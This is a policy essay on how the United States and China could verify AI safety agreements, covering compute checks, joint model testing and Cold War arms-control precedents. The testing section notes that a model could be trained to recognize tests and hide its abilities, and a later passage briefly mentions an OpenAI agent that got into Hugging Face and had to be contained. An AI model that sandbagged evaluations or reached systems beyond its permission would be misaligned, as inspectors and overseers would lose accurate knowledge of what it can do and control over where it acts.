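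Interviews and whistleblowers could help find secret data centers. These need researchers, builders, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Suppose a project employs 500 people and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. With 20 people, it is only about 10 percent. As AI takes over more of AI development, secret projects will need fewer people, so this method will probably become less effective.

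Whistleblowing is also a less reliable check on China than on the United States. An American engineer who exposed a secret project could talk to reporters and members of Congress and might become famous, while a Chinese engineer could go to prison. Washington would therefore have good reason to doubt that an absence of whistleblowers in China meant compliance. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs among the simplest and most ready methods, but say that their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

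Both governments will spy on each other whatever they agree to. Spies can find things that no inspector would be allowed to see. But a government that reveals what it knows may lose its source, and if it keeps the evidence secret, other countries have to take its word.

### Testing models together

Some promises are about what a model can do, so inspectors would need to test the model itself. Experts from both countries could agree on a set of questions about, say, making pathogens, and watch the model answer them on a guarded computer. Bucknall and colleagues consider joint testing harder for rivals than joint work on verification. Good questions about biological weapons contain dangerous knowledge, and the answers would reveal the model's military uses to a rival.

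Inspectors would also have to confirm that they were testing the right model. A company could submit a weakened version and release a stronger one, or train its model to recognize tests and hide its abilities. Repeating part of the training would help inspectors detect a substituted model, but it wouldn't help much with hidden abilities. The tests are also falling behind the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

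American companies already restrict what friendly inspectors can publish. The American nonprofit METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's consent and a high level of access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company did not want to give other developers information that could speed up their work. Anthropic would presumably show a Chinese government inspector much less. This is some evidence against Harack's optimism, although a yes-or-no check of a single rule would reveal less than METR's broad assessment.

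### When computing power says less about danger

Most of these methods check how much computing a country uses. That works well if only huge projects can produce dangerous models, but the link between the amount of computing used and how dangerous a model is has been weakening.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define frontier models. On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every data center large enough to use them dangerously.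 That assumption fails if smaller data centers are enough. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's figure covered most Claude models, and the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods discovered since make training about three times as efficient. If so, a developer would need about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5 today, and more to match Fable 5.2.

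If Nesov's guess is right, inspectors have some time, but perhaps not much. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, matching Fable 5 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years from now. Around 3,600 H100s could do that in three months. Baker and colleagues designed their detection methods for projects with thousands of chips, so this one would be near the lower limit of what they could detect. So a promise not to train such a model might be checkable in 2026 but nearly uncheckable in 2028. Checks on how countries *use* models should work for longer, since running many thousands of copies of an AI agent takes a lot of chips.

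Several people have proposed measuring something other than total computing power. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means it predicts better. Each company would promise not to train a model below an agreed loss until it could better understand and monitor its models.

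In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea and calls loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A cheater could also submit an older, weaker model for measurement.

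*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. The company would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, work on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of the company's computing power, and serving customers rises to 51 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how computing power is divided, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents.

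Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, still enough for a major project. They also admit they have no clear definition of work on capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

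### Which promises can the two sides check?

The ratings below are rough judgments about what the United States and China could check on each other in late 2026.

| Promise | Best way to check it | Easiest way to cheat | How checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to publish a dangerous model for download | Look online | Leak it through someone else | High |
| To make DNA suppliers screen their customers | Place test orders | Screen only the orders that look like tests | High, if both allow test orders |
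| To declare every large data center | Satellite images, chip records and monitored gates | Disguise a site or scatter the chips | Fairly high for the biggest sites |
| To test models for agreed dangers before release | Joint tests, and proof that the tested model is the released one | Submit a weaker version | Medium |
| Not to train models above an agreed size | Chip counts, power meters, repeated training and informants | Train in a hidden data center | Low to medium |
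| To warn of serious AI incidents | Compare the warnings with what each side finds on its own networks | Keep quiet | Low |
| To stop making AI more capable | Audits of research as well as computing | Call the work safety research | Low |
| To keep humans in charge of military decisions | Interviews and observed exercises | Switch the software to automatic in a war | Very low |

The promise in the last row is the one Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen, according to Bessent. Baker and colleagues note that small AI systems are often enough for narrow military purposes, so counting chips wouldn't help either side check that the other is keeping the promise. This matters less if each military wants human control anyway, but a promise like this cannot do much to reassure a government that suspects the other side's military doesn't.

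The strongest promises are mostly among the hardest to check. Knowing where a rival's data centers are does little to reassure a government that wants to stop that rival from building superintelligence, but the government would need that information before it could check any more ambitious promise.

Experts share at least some common ground. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese and Western researchers jointly examine how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that each could check. They caution that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

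### What counts as a breach?

Suppose the two countries limit the size of training projects, and a power meter in a Chinese data center stops working for nine hours. Beijing blames an electrical fault, while Washington suspects that engineers switched the meter off to hide something. Inspectors can report how long the data are missing, but the two governments must decide whether the gap breaks the agreement. They could settle some of this in advance, such as by allowing a certain number of missing hours per month. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself.

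Other disputes would be harder to foresee. A company might stay just below the limit in training and then spend months improving the same model in ways the agreement did not mention. American officials could call this cheating while Chinese officials called it ordinary product development. More accurate meters would not settle the argument, because both sides would agree on the facts.

The limit could also be the wrong one. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a country follows a rule from whether the rule makes anyone safer. Both countries could prove that they had never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and one of their models could still help a terrorist make a virus.

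Once inspectors find a clear breach, someone has to respond. International nuclear inspectors report violations mainly to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. The main penalty either country could impose on the other would be to stop complying itself. A government that still believed a race could end in disaster might hesitate to do that over one hidden data center. A rival that expected this would have less reason to fear being caught.

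## What happened when rivals tried this with other dangers?

The United States and the Soviet Union made several weapons agreements while each was preparing to fight the other, so rivals can sometimes cooperate with very little trust. These agreements worked best when each side wanted to do its own part anyway or could see what the other was doing. When cheating was easy to hide and seemed worthwhile, the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale. The nearest precedent for AI is a 2015 US–China pledge against commercial hacking, which seemed to work for a while and then broke down.

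### The pause in nuclear testing, 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to stop too. It had just finished a large test series, and the Americans were about to begin one. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) recounts that President Eisenhower reacted angrily, went ahead with the American series, and then agreed to a pause from 31 October. Both sides hurried to test as much as they could before then. The Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October, and Eisenhower chose to overlook two more on 1 and 3 November, after the pause had begun.

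Each government committed not to test as long as the other didn't, without a treaty or inspectors, while negotiators in Geneva worked on a permanent ban. Washington had accepted partly because most of its experts thought seismographs could pick up underground explosions. The experts then analyzed the last American tests, and in January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the smallest underground test they could reliably detect was about 20 kilotons, not 5. They could therefore miss a test the size of the Hiroshima bomb, which was about 15 kilotons.

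The Americans therefore wanted far more inspections on Soviet soil than the three a year that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept. A country can have something to hide even if it is not cheating. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Moscow feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated the size of its arsenal.

The American promise expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said the United States considered itself free to test but would announce any new tests in advance. Neither side tested for another 20 months, apart from some American experiments with a yield of less than a pound of TNT. In April 1961 US intelligence judged that the Soviets had probably not cheated. But officials in the new Kennedy administration worried more and more that they would, and a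 crisis over Berlin made both governments less patient. On 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. The Americans followed on 15 September.

So the pause ended before either side had caught the other in a serious violation. Fear of undetected cheating did much to end it, and a technical discovery had increased that fear. Kaplan's disclosure about how little computing most Claude models needed has similarly reduced hopes of checking an AI agreement. The rush of tests in 1958 is also a warning about AI. If two governments announced that training would pause next spring, every developer would have a reason to start its largest project this winter.

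McDonnell finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed the pause. The United States was ahead in nuclear technology, so a lasting ban would have preserved its lead. Some models of AI races predict that the country that is behind will refuse to stop. The Soviet offer is only a weak counterexample, because its timing suited Moscow so well.

Two years later the negotiators succeeded by seeking a narrower ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but allowed underground tests. In 1959 Khrushchev had rejected a ban that covered only atmospheric tests. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says public fear of radioactive fallout forced the governments to resume negotiations.

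### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts. The two leaders signed no agreement, and Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes their pledges as politically but not legally binding, and impossible to verify.

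Bush planned to carry out the American cuts whether or not Moscow responded, so on his side this was parallel action. But some Russian steps depended on American ones. In January 1992, President Boris Yeltsin promised to halve Russia's stock of short-range weapons for aircraft, and to put the remaining half into storage if the United States took a matching step.

The two governments had compatible but not identical goals. After Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet warheads. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, found no clear evidence that the same worry motivated the Soviet leadership. Several senior people in Moscow doubted that the American offer was genuine. They may have changed their minds because the country was short of money. An internal estimate put the savings at about 11 billion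 roubles.

The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and destroying them in 2003. Russia has published little proof of what it did. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* puts the Soviet stock at between 12,000 and nearly 21,700 weapons in 1991 and the Russian stock at about 1,850 in 2017, a fall of 85 to 91 percent. Moscow may have broken some of its promises and still have got rid of most of the weapons, many of which it could no longer afford to guard.

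Gorbachev had tried a one-sided gesture before and got a much worse response. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. President Reagan's officials dismissed the move as propaganda, partly because they believed the Soviets had already finished their planned tests. In Kydd's terms, the signal was weak because the Soviets seemed to be giving up little. Gorbachev renewed the halt several times, and the United States never joined it, but the two governments restarted talks on testing and ran a joint experiment in measuring explosions in 1988.

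Bidgood and Revill conclude from the contrast that "a fair amount of trust and mutual respect must already exist" before a rival will read such a gesture correctly. By 1991 Bush had known Gorbachev for six years, and the two had just cooperated in responding to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But Bush also offered much more than Gorbachev had in 1985, and called him to explain the offer before going on television. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

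### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without asking for anything in return. A committee of scientists had told him that germs were slow, unreliable and unpredictable on the battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence. His decision helped start negotiations, and on 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union released identical drafts of a treaty. The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and a country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

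The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

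Western governments suspected a violation but badly underestimated its scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain. This should lower hopes that informants will expose secret AI projects. If each of the 30,000 people involved had even a 0.5 percent chance of speaking out in a given year, the secret could not have lasted a month. In a closed state with a strong security service, the real chance must have been hundreds of times smaller.

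Some Soviet officials may have thought the Americans were cheating too. The United States destroyed its stocks in public and invited the Soviet health minister to tour a converted laboratory. Yet Bidgood and Revill cite a prominent Russian expert on the United States who said the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. If that is right, the ban failed as it would in an assurance game, where a government that is sure its rival is racing has no reason to hold back. But the expert's claim is also a convenient excuse, and the Soviet military may simply have wanted the weapons.

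The United States did not restart its offensive biological weapons program when it learned about the Soviet one, because it had given up the weapons for its own reasons. The treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which still wanted them.

### The treaty with inspectors

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of these and the United States 846, the Federation of American Scientists reports.

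The verification worked in stages:

- Each side declared where its missiles were and how many it had.
- Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors visited to check the declared numbers.
- Inspectors then watched crews blow the missiles up, burn their stages or cut them in half.
- For the first three years, each side could make up to 20 visits a year to listed sites at short notice.
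- Inspectors lived beside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and monitored what came out.
- Neither side could hide missiles from the other's satellites or interfere with the satellites themselves.

American teams carried out 452 inspections, and their colleagues escorted 270 foreign teams around American and West European sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

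The American and Soviet governments were still rivals when they began to negotiate. Preliminary talks opened in the autumn of 1980, and the Soviets walked out in November 1983 when American missiles started to arrive in Europe. The two sides' goals were at most compatible, since each mainly wanted the other's missiles gone. According to the U.S. Department of Defense account of the talks, Moscow accepted intrusive inspections in principle only in October 1986, after Gorbachev had been in power for a year and a half. So trust played some part, since the inspections were made possible by a Soviet leader whom Reagan was starting to believe. Once agreed, they made it unnecessary to rely on that belief.

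Some trust grew afterwards among the people involved in the inspections. An American colonel who had been one of the first commanders at Votkinsk told The Moscow Times (2012) that he still had "the greatest respect" for the Soviet officers there. Some of the young Soviet interpreters married American inspectors. These relationships did not save the treaty decades later, when other people were in charge.

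The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on 31 May 2001. In July 2014 the United States first publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher if it was meant for ships or aircraft, and to test one over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. American intelligence later said that Russia had done both with the same missile and combined the results. Moscow denied any violation and accused Washington of several. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and also complained that the treaty left China free to build as many such missiles as it liked.

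The INF Treaty is the best example of rivals relying on inspections instead of trust, but it worked only for a limited time and a narrow purpose. Inspectors could confirm that a known missile had been eliminated. It was harder to deal with a new missile designed to get around the treaty's wording, and inspections had ended by the time one appeared.

### Locks and a hotline

In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the basic design of permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. Better Soviet locks protected Americans whatever Moscow offered in return, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that destroyed the United States. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The Soviets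 installed their own controls, but outsiders cannot tell how much American advice influenced them.

By the definitions used here, this was coordination. Washington had to believe that Soviet leaders wanted to control their own weapons, but it didn't need a promise from Moscow or trust in Soviet intentions. RAND argues that earlier contact between experts made the exchange possible, and that a lack of such contact got in the way when Washington considered similar help for China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which would raise the danger.

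The same worry is stronger with AI because many safety techniques also make a model more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce better-rated ones. The technique can make a model refuse to help with a bioweapon, but it can also make it follow the Communist Party's line or serve an army more reliably. The closest AI equivalent of the lock would be something that helps a developer shut down a runaway agent and does little else.

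The hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes waited hours for each other's messages. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, and it opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than a telephone because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding and give leaders time to think.

The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of their hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American planes were flying towards the fighting. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The planned AI incident channel is meant to prevent similar misunderstandings.

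The hotline has survived every bad period since, probably because it costs almost nothing and neither side loses by having it. But it doesn't limit any weapons, and it works only if someone answers. The American and Chinese defense ministries agreed to set up their own line in 2008, but it didn't help in February 2023, when China's minister refused to talk about the balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The history supports them, since the Soviets treated the line as something to use in a crisis, while Beijing has treated a conversation as a favor it can withhold.

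### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. They also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline for urgent cases, much like the arrangement they now have for AI.

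The two governments had different but compatible goals. The United States wanted to protect its companies while continuing its own spying. China had long denied stealing for profit, and it wanted to avoid the sanctions that the Obama administration was openly considering in the weeks before Xi's visit.

There were no inspectors, but private security companies were already watching. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China. The company counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016). FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. In June, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quoted security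 executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word.

It is much less clear that the pledge caused the fall. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met. Lawfare notes that FireEye's monthly count fell from between 60 and 70 in 2014 to below 10 by the autumn of 2015, so most of the fall came before the pledge could have had any effect. FireEye pointed to several other causes. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control. In 2013 FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant had publicly identified a Chinese army unit as the source of a large hacking campaign, and in 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers.

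Some American officials took credit for the decline. John Carlin of the Justice Department pointed to those charges, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Kevin Mandia, who had founded Mandiant, thought the embarrassment they caused also mattered. But the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, in the run-up to the agreement, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. That timing suggests that the threat of sanctions, or the wish for a successful summit, did more to reduce the attacks than the signed promise.

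The figures are also limited to break-ins that one company noticed, so hackers who became better at hiding would look like hackers who had stopped. They include all kinds of intrusions, while the pledge covered only theft for commercial gain. FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups still at work after the pledge, and their victims included semiconductor companies. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a spy who copies a chip design is helping the army, a company or both.

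The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the limits the two sides had agreed on. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing secrets from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war. China had less to gain from pleasing Washington, and its civilian spies had taken over much of the work from the army units that Mandiant had exposed.

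### Did trust come first?

| Case | Trust beforehand? | Goals | How each side checked | Why it lasted or ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pause, 1958–61 | Little | Partly shared: to slow the arms race | Seismographs, which turned out too weak | Fear of secret tests, then the Berlin crisis |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | A fair amount | Compatible: safer warheads, lower costs | No agreed checks | Mostly carried out, because both wanted rid of the weapons |
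| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Little | Shared only on paper | None | Moscow broke it in secret; Washington kept to it for its own reasons |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Some, and only recent; more grew among inspectors | Compatible: each wanted the other's missiles gone | Inspections and satellites | Held for many years, then failed over a new missile |
| Nuclear locks, early 1960s | Little, but experts had met | Shared: no unauthorized launch | None needed | A one-off transfer with nothing to break |
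| Hotline, 1963 | Little | Shared: no war by mistake | Regular test messages | Still in use; cheap for both sides |
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Little | Compatible: less theft, no sanctions | Private security companies | Faded as relations worsened and the pressure changed |

Only the withdrawals of 1991, in which the two sides had no way to check each other, fit the idea that trust has to come first. The other cases started with little trust or, for the INF Treaty, with trust that had barely begun to form. The test pause collapsed despite a shared goal, while the INF Treaty did well with goals that were merely compatible.

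McDonnell studied three early Cold War cases and found that cooperation was more likely when neither side expected to gain an advantage, when leaders were thinking years ahead, and when cheating was hard to hide. All three seem to matter. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other's planes photograph its territory. Cheating would have been obvious because it would have meant turning a plane away. Moscow still refused within two weeks, because the Soviets already knew where the American bases were, while the Americans did not know where most Soviet bases were.

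The agreement behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 worked much better. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and neither fell behind the other by doing so. Between 1964 and 1966 they settled their main dispute, over how far the United States could share nuclear weapons with West Germany and its other allies. Keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists has the same structure, because the two leading powers would again be working together to stop others from catching up.

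These seven cases are too few to prove a general rule. Bidgood and Revill say that three cases cannot support general conclusions, and seven are not much better. Five yes-or-no factors, such as trust and inspections, can combine in 32 ways, and seven cases can show at most seven of them. Some factors also occurred together. The INF Treaty had inspectors, a reforming Soviet leader and a Soviet economy in trouble, so we cannot separate their effects. Six of the seven cases also involve the same two countries, and famous agreements are easier to find than obscure talks that failed.

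### How AI differs

Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, so the leaders who signed a treaty could order their forces to obey it. Almost all advanced AI, however, is built by private companies. A president who promised to hold back American models would have to compel several rich companies that do not answer to him as generals do. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can force one company to withdraw its models, but a long pause would be a much larger demand.

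Private ownership also makes it easier to deny responsibility. The 2015 pledge covered only theft that a government "knowingly" supported, so Beijing could blame any hacker who was not on its payroll. The Soviet Union did the reverse with Biopreparat, disguising a military program as civilian industry. A government that wanted to continue a banned AI project could use either method.

Software is easy to copy. An inspector who has watched a crew cut a missile in half knows that the missile is gone. But at one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a wallet-sized drive. The model's owner could delete it in front of inspectors and keep another copy in a drawer.

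AI also lacks an agreed unit to count. The INF Treaty listed missiles by type and range, and a nuclear test is an explosion of a certain size. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about definitions for years, and estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range weapons in 1991 differed by almost 10,000. The obvious unit for AI is computing power, but it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

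AI also changes much faster. The INF Treaty took about seven years from the first preliminary talks to the signing. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, the computing needed to build a given model would fall by a factor of about 2,200 in that time. A limit that seemed strict when the talks opened would be meaningless by the signing. Bidgood and Revill suggest that restraint is more likely once the development of a weapon has leveled off, as it largely had for both sides by 1991. AI has not leveled off, which suggests early restraint is less likely, although the superpowers stopped nuclear tests for nearly three years in the middle of an arms race.

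These differences make the biological weapons ban a closer comparison for AI than the missile treaty. Biological research can serve both medicine and weapons, and civilian institutes can do it in ordinary buildings. But biological weapons had little commercial value, so Nixon could give them up without hurting any large industry. Advanced AI earns its makers a great deal of money, so a government that held it back would face continuing economic losses, and its companies would lobby to end the restraint.

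Commercial value can also help to enforce an agreement. The United States could threaten sanctions in 2015 because Chinese companies wanted to do business there. Unlike missile forces, AI companies usually have foreign customers, so a country could close its market to them if their government broke an agreement. This threat only works while the two countries still trade, and each new round of export controls and blacklists leaves Chinese AI companies with less American business to lose.

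## Should the two governments settle for parallel action or seek more?

Almost everyone who wants the United States and China to talk about AI safety would start with parallel action, but they disagree about whether to stop there. Parallel action can reduce dangers that each country can control at home. It does little about a model that one country publishes and criminals elsewhere misuse, or about a race in which neither side dares to slow down. To reduce those dangers, the governments would have to make promises to each other, and one of them might want something in return.

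### The case for modest aims

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for "AI safety in parallel" because even leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful. An agreement to take the same precautions could therefore commit both countries to precautions that fail. Sheehan thinks it matters far more that each country gets better at building AI safely.

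Talks would help by giving each side confidence that the other understands the dangers, even if neither trusts the other's intentions. If Chinese officials say they take AI-designed viruses very seriously, the Americans can't just believe them, but they can ask which tests Chinese developers run and what result would stop a release. Officials who have worked on the problem can answer in detail. Sheehan would combine the impression their answers give with an analysis of China's interests to predict what Beijing might do.

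A government can understand a danger and still accept the risk. A rival with excellent tests might even develop AI faster because it thinks it can spot trouble in time. Sheehan concedes that understanding doesn't guarantee action, and that parallel action "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. That would be hard, because many of the tools for checking compliance with a stricter agreement don't exist yet.

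MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings between technical experts in which neither side gives anything up. The experts would compare ways to test for a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and defective AI-written code that could damage critical infrastructure. Chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure to restrict open models would stay off the agenda. Beijing would see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its companies and might stop sharing anything.

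This plan avoids the question of open models, where one country's safeguards protect it least. MacCarthy and Schonander would let experts discuss how to make these models safer, but they call that an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the only reliable way to prevent the misuse of a dangerous open model is not to publish it. But restrictions could also take useful tools away from defenders. Xiao notes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face.

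### Guidelines and red lines

In Hass and Chan, Kyle Chan goes slightly further and proposes common nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, with shared definitions of high-risk uses. These would help prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for the least restrictive model in either country. If American models helped with 5 percent of dangerous requests and Chinese models with 60 percent, cutting the American figure to 1 percent would do little to hinder a criminal who could use the Chinese models.

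If criminals can avoid one country's strict safeguards by switching to a foreign model, there is good reason to want common standards. But each government also has less reason to adopt strict safeguards, so voluntary standards may not be enough. The country with weaker safeguards would still gain by improving them, since terrorists could attack either country. Both governments have had that reason to act for some time, but neither has publicly required a biological test.

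Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the two governments to "define red lines" around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. Each would then know what the other would treat as an attack. Otherwise, Washington might order what it considers routine spying and provoke a response it did not expect.

MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to hope for in the next phase of talks. A red line also works only if each side can tell who crossed it, and hackers usually hide their identity. The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking was such a red line, and three years later the two governments disagreed about whether China had broken it.

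### What Chinese scholars propose

Chinese scholars are about as cautious as the Americans. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao says sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and suggests exercises in which officials from both countries practice responding to an AI failure that looks like an attack. In a later essay, Xiao proposes a joint technical working group and named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao also proposes safe places for researchers to meet, perhaps in third countries, because some worry that joining such discussions could make it harder for them to travel later.

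Xiao thinks official dialogue needs a minimum of mutual confidence, and asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. But in November Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. An American official could reply that if Washington agreed to this, Beijing could delay any restriction by scheduling another meeting.

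Xiao expects the two governments to find it easiest to show goodwill on protecting children and helping workers whose jobs AI changes. That is probably right, but success there would be poor evidence that they could agree about weapons.

The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes other proposals from May, none of them official policy. Sun Chenghao would extend the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and add detailed methods for assessing risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

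Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants China and the United States to exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, which is slightly more demanding than parallel action. China, Cai writes, would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines. Sheehan would give China a safety technique if its use there protected Americans, even if China gave nothing in return. Cai would expect a fair exchange, so a Chinese delegation might wait to see what the Americans offered before offering anything itself.

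### Pressure first, or no limits at all

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, is much more suspicious in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire expects Beijing to use talks mainly to get technology. McGuire estimates that China was only about eight months behind the United States in May 2026, and argues that it will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. McGuire also thinks any agreement now would be impossible to verify.

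McGuire would talk only about safety while tightening export controls as far as possible. Chinese factories will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms, so closing the gaps in the controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would be more afraid of getting caught cheating. MacCarthy and Schonander criticize McGuire for treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits. But McGuire leaves those limits for later, so the two plans for the talks are fairly similar.

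A wider lead could also have the opposite effect, since a country that is far behind may race whatever the leader does, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. McGuire points out that the superpowers signed two agreements within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis, but Moscow also responded by building many more missiles. The plan also requires the United States to accept limits on its own AI when its lead is greatest, and a future president might see no reason to do so.

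Other people oppose limits altogether. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* cites a post in which Trump said his own leadership and regulatory powers were enough protection. The best argument for this position is that a country that slows down loses medical and economic benefits now to guard against dangers that may never appear, and may also let its rival write the rules.

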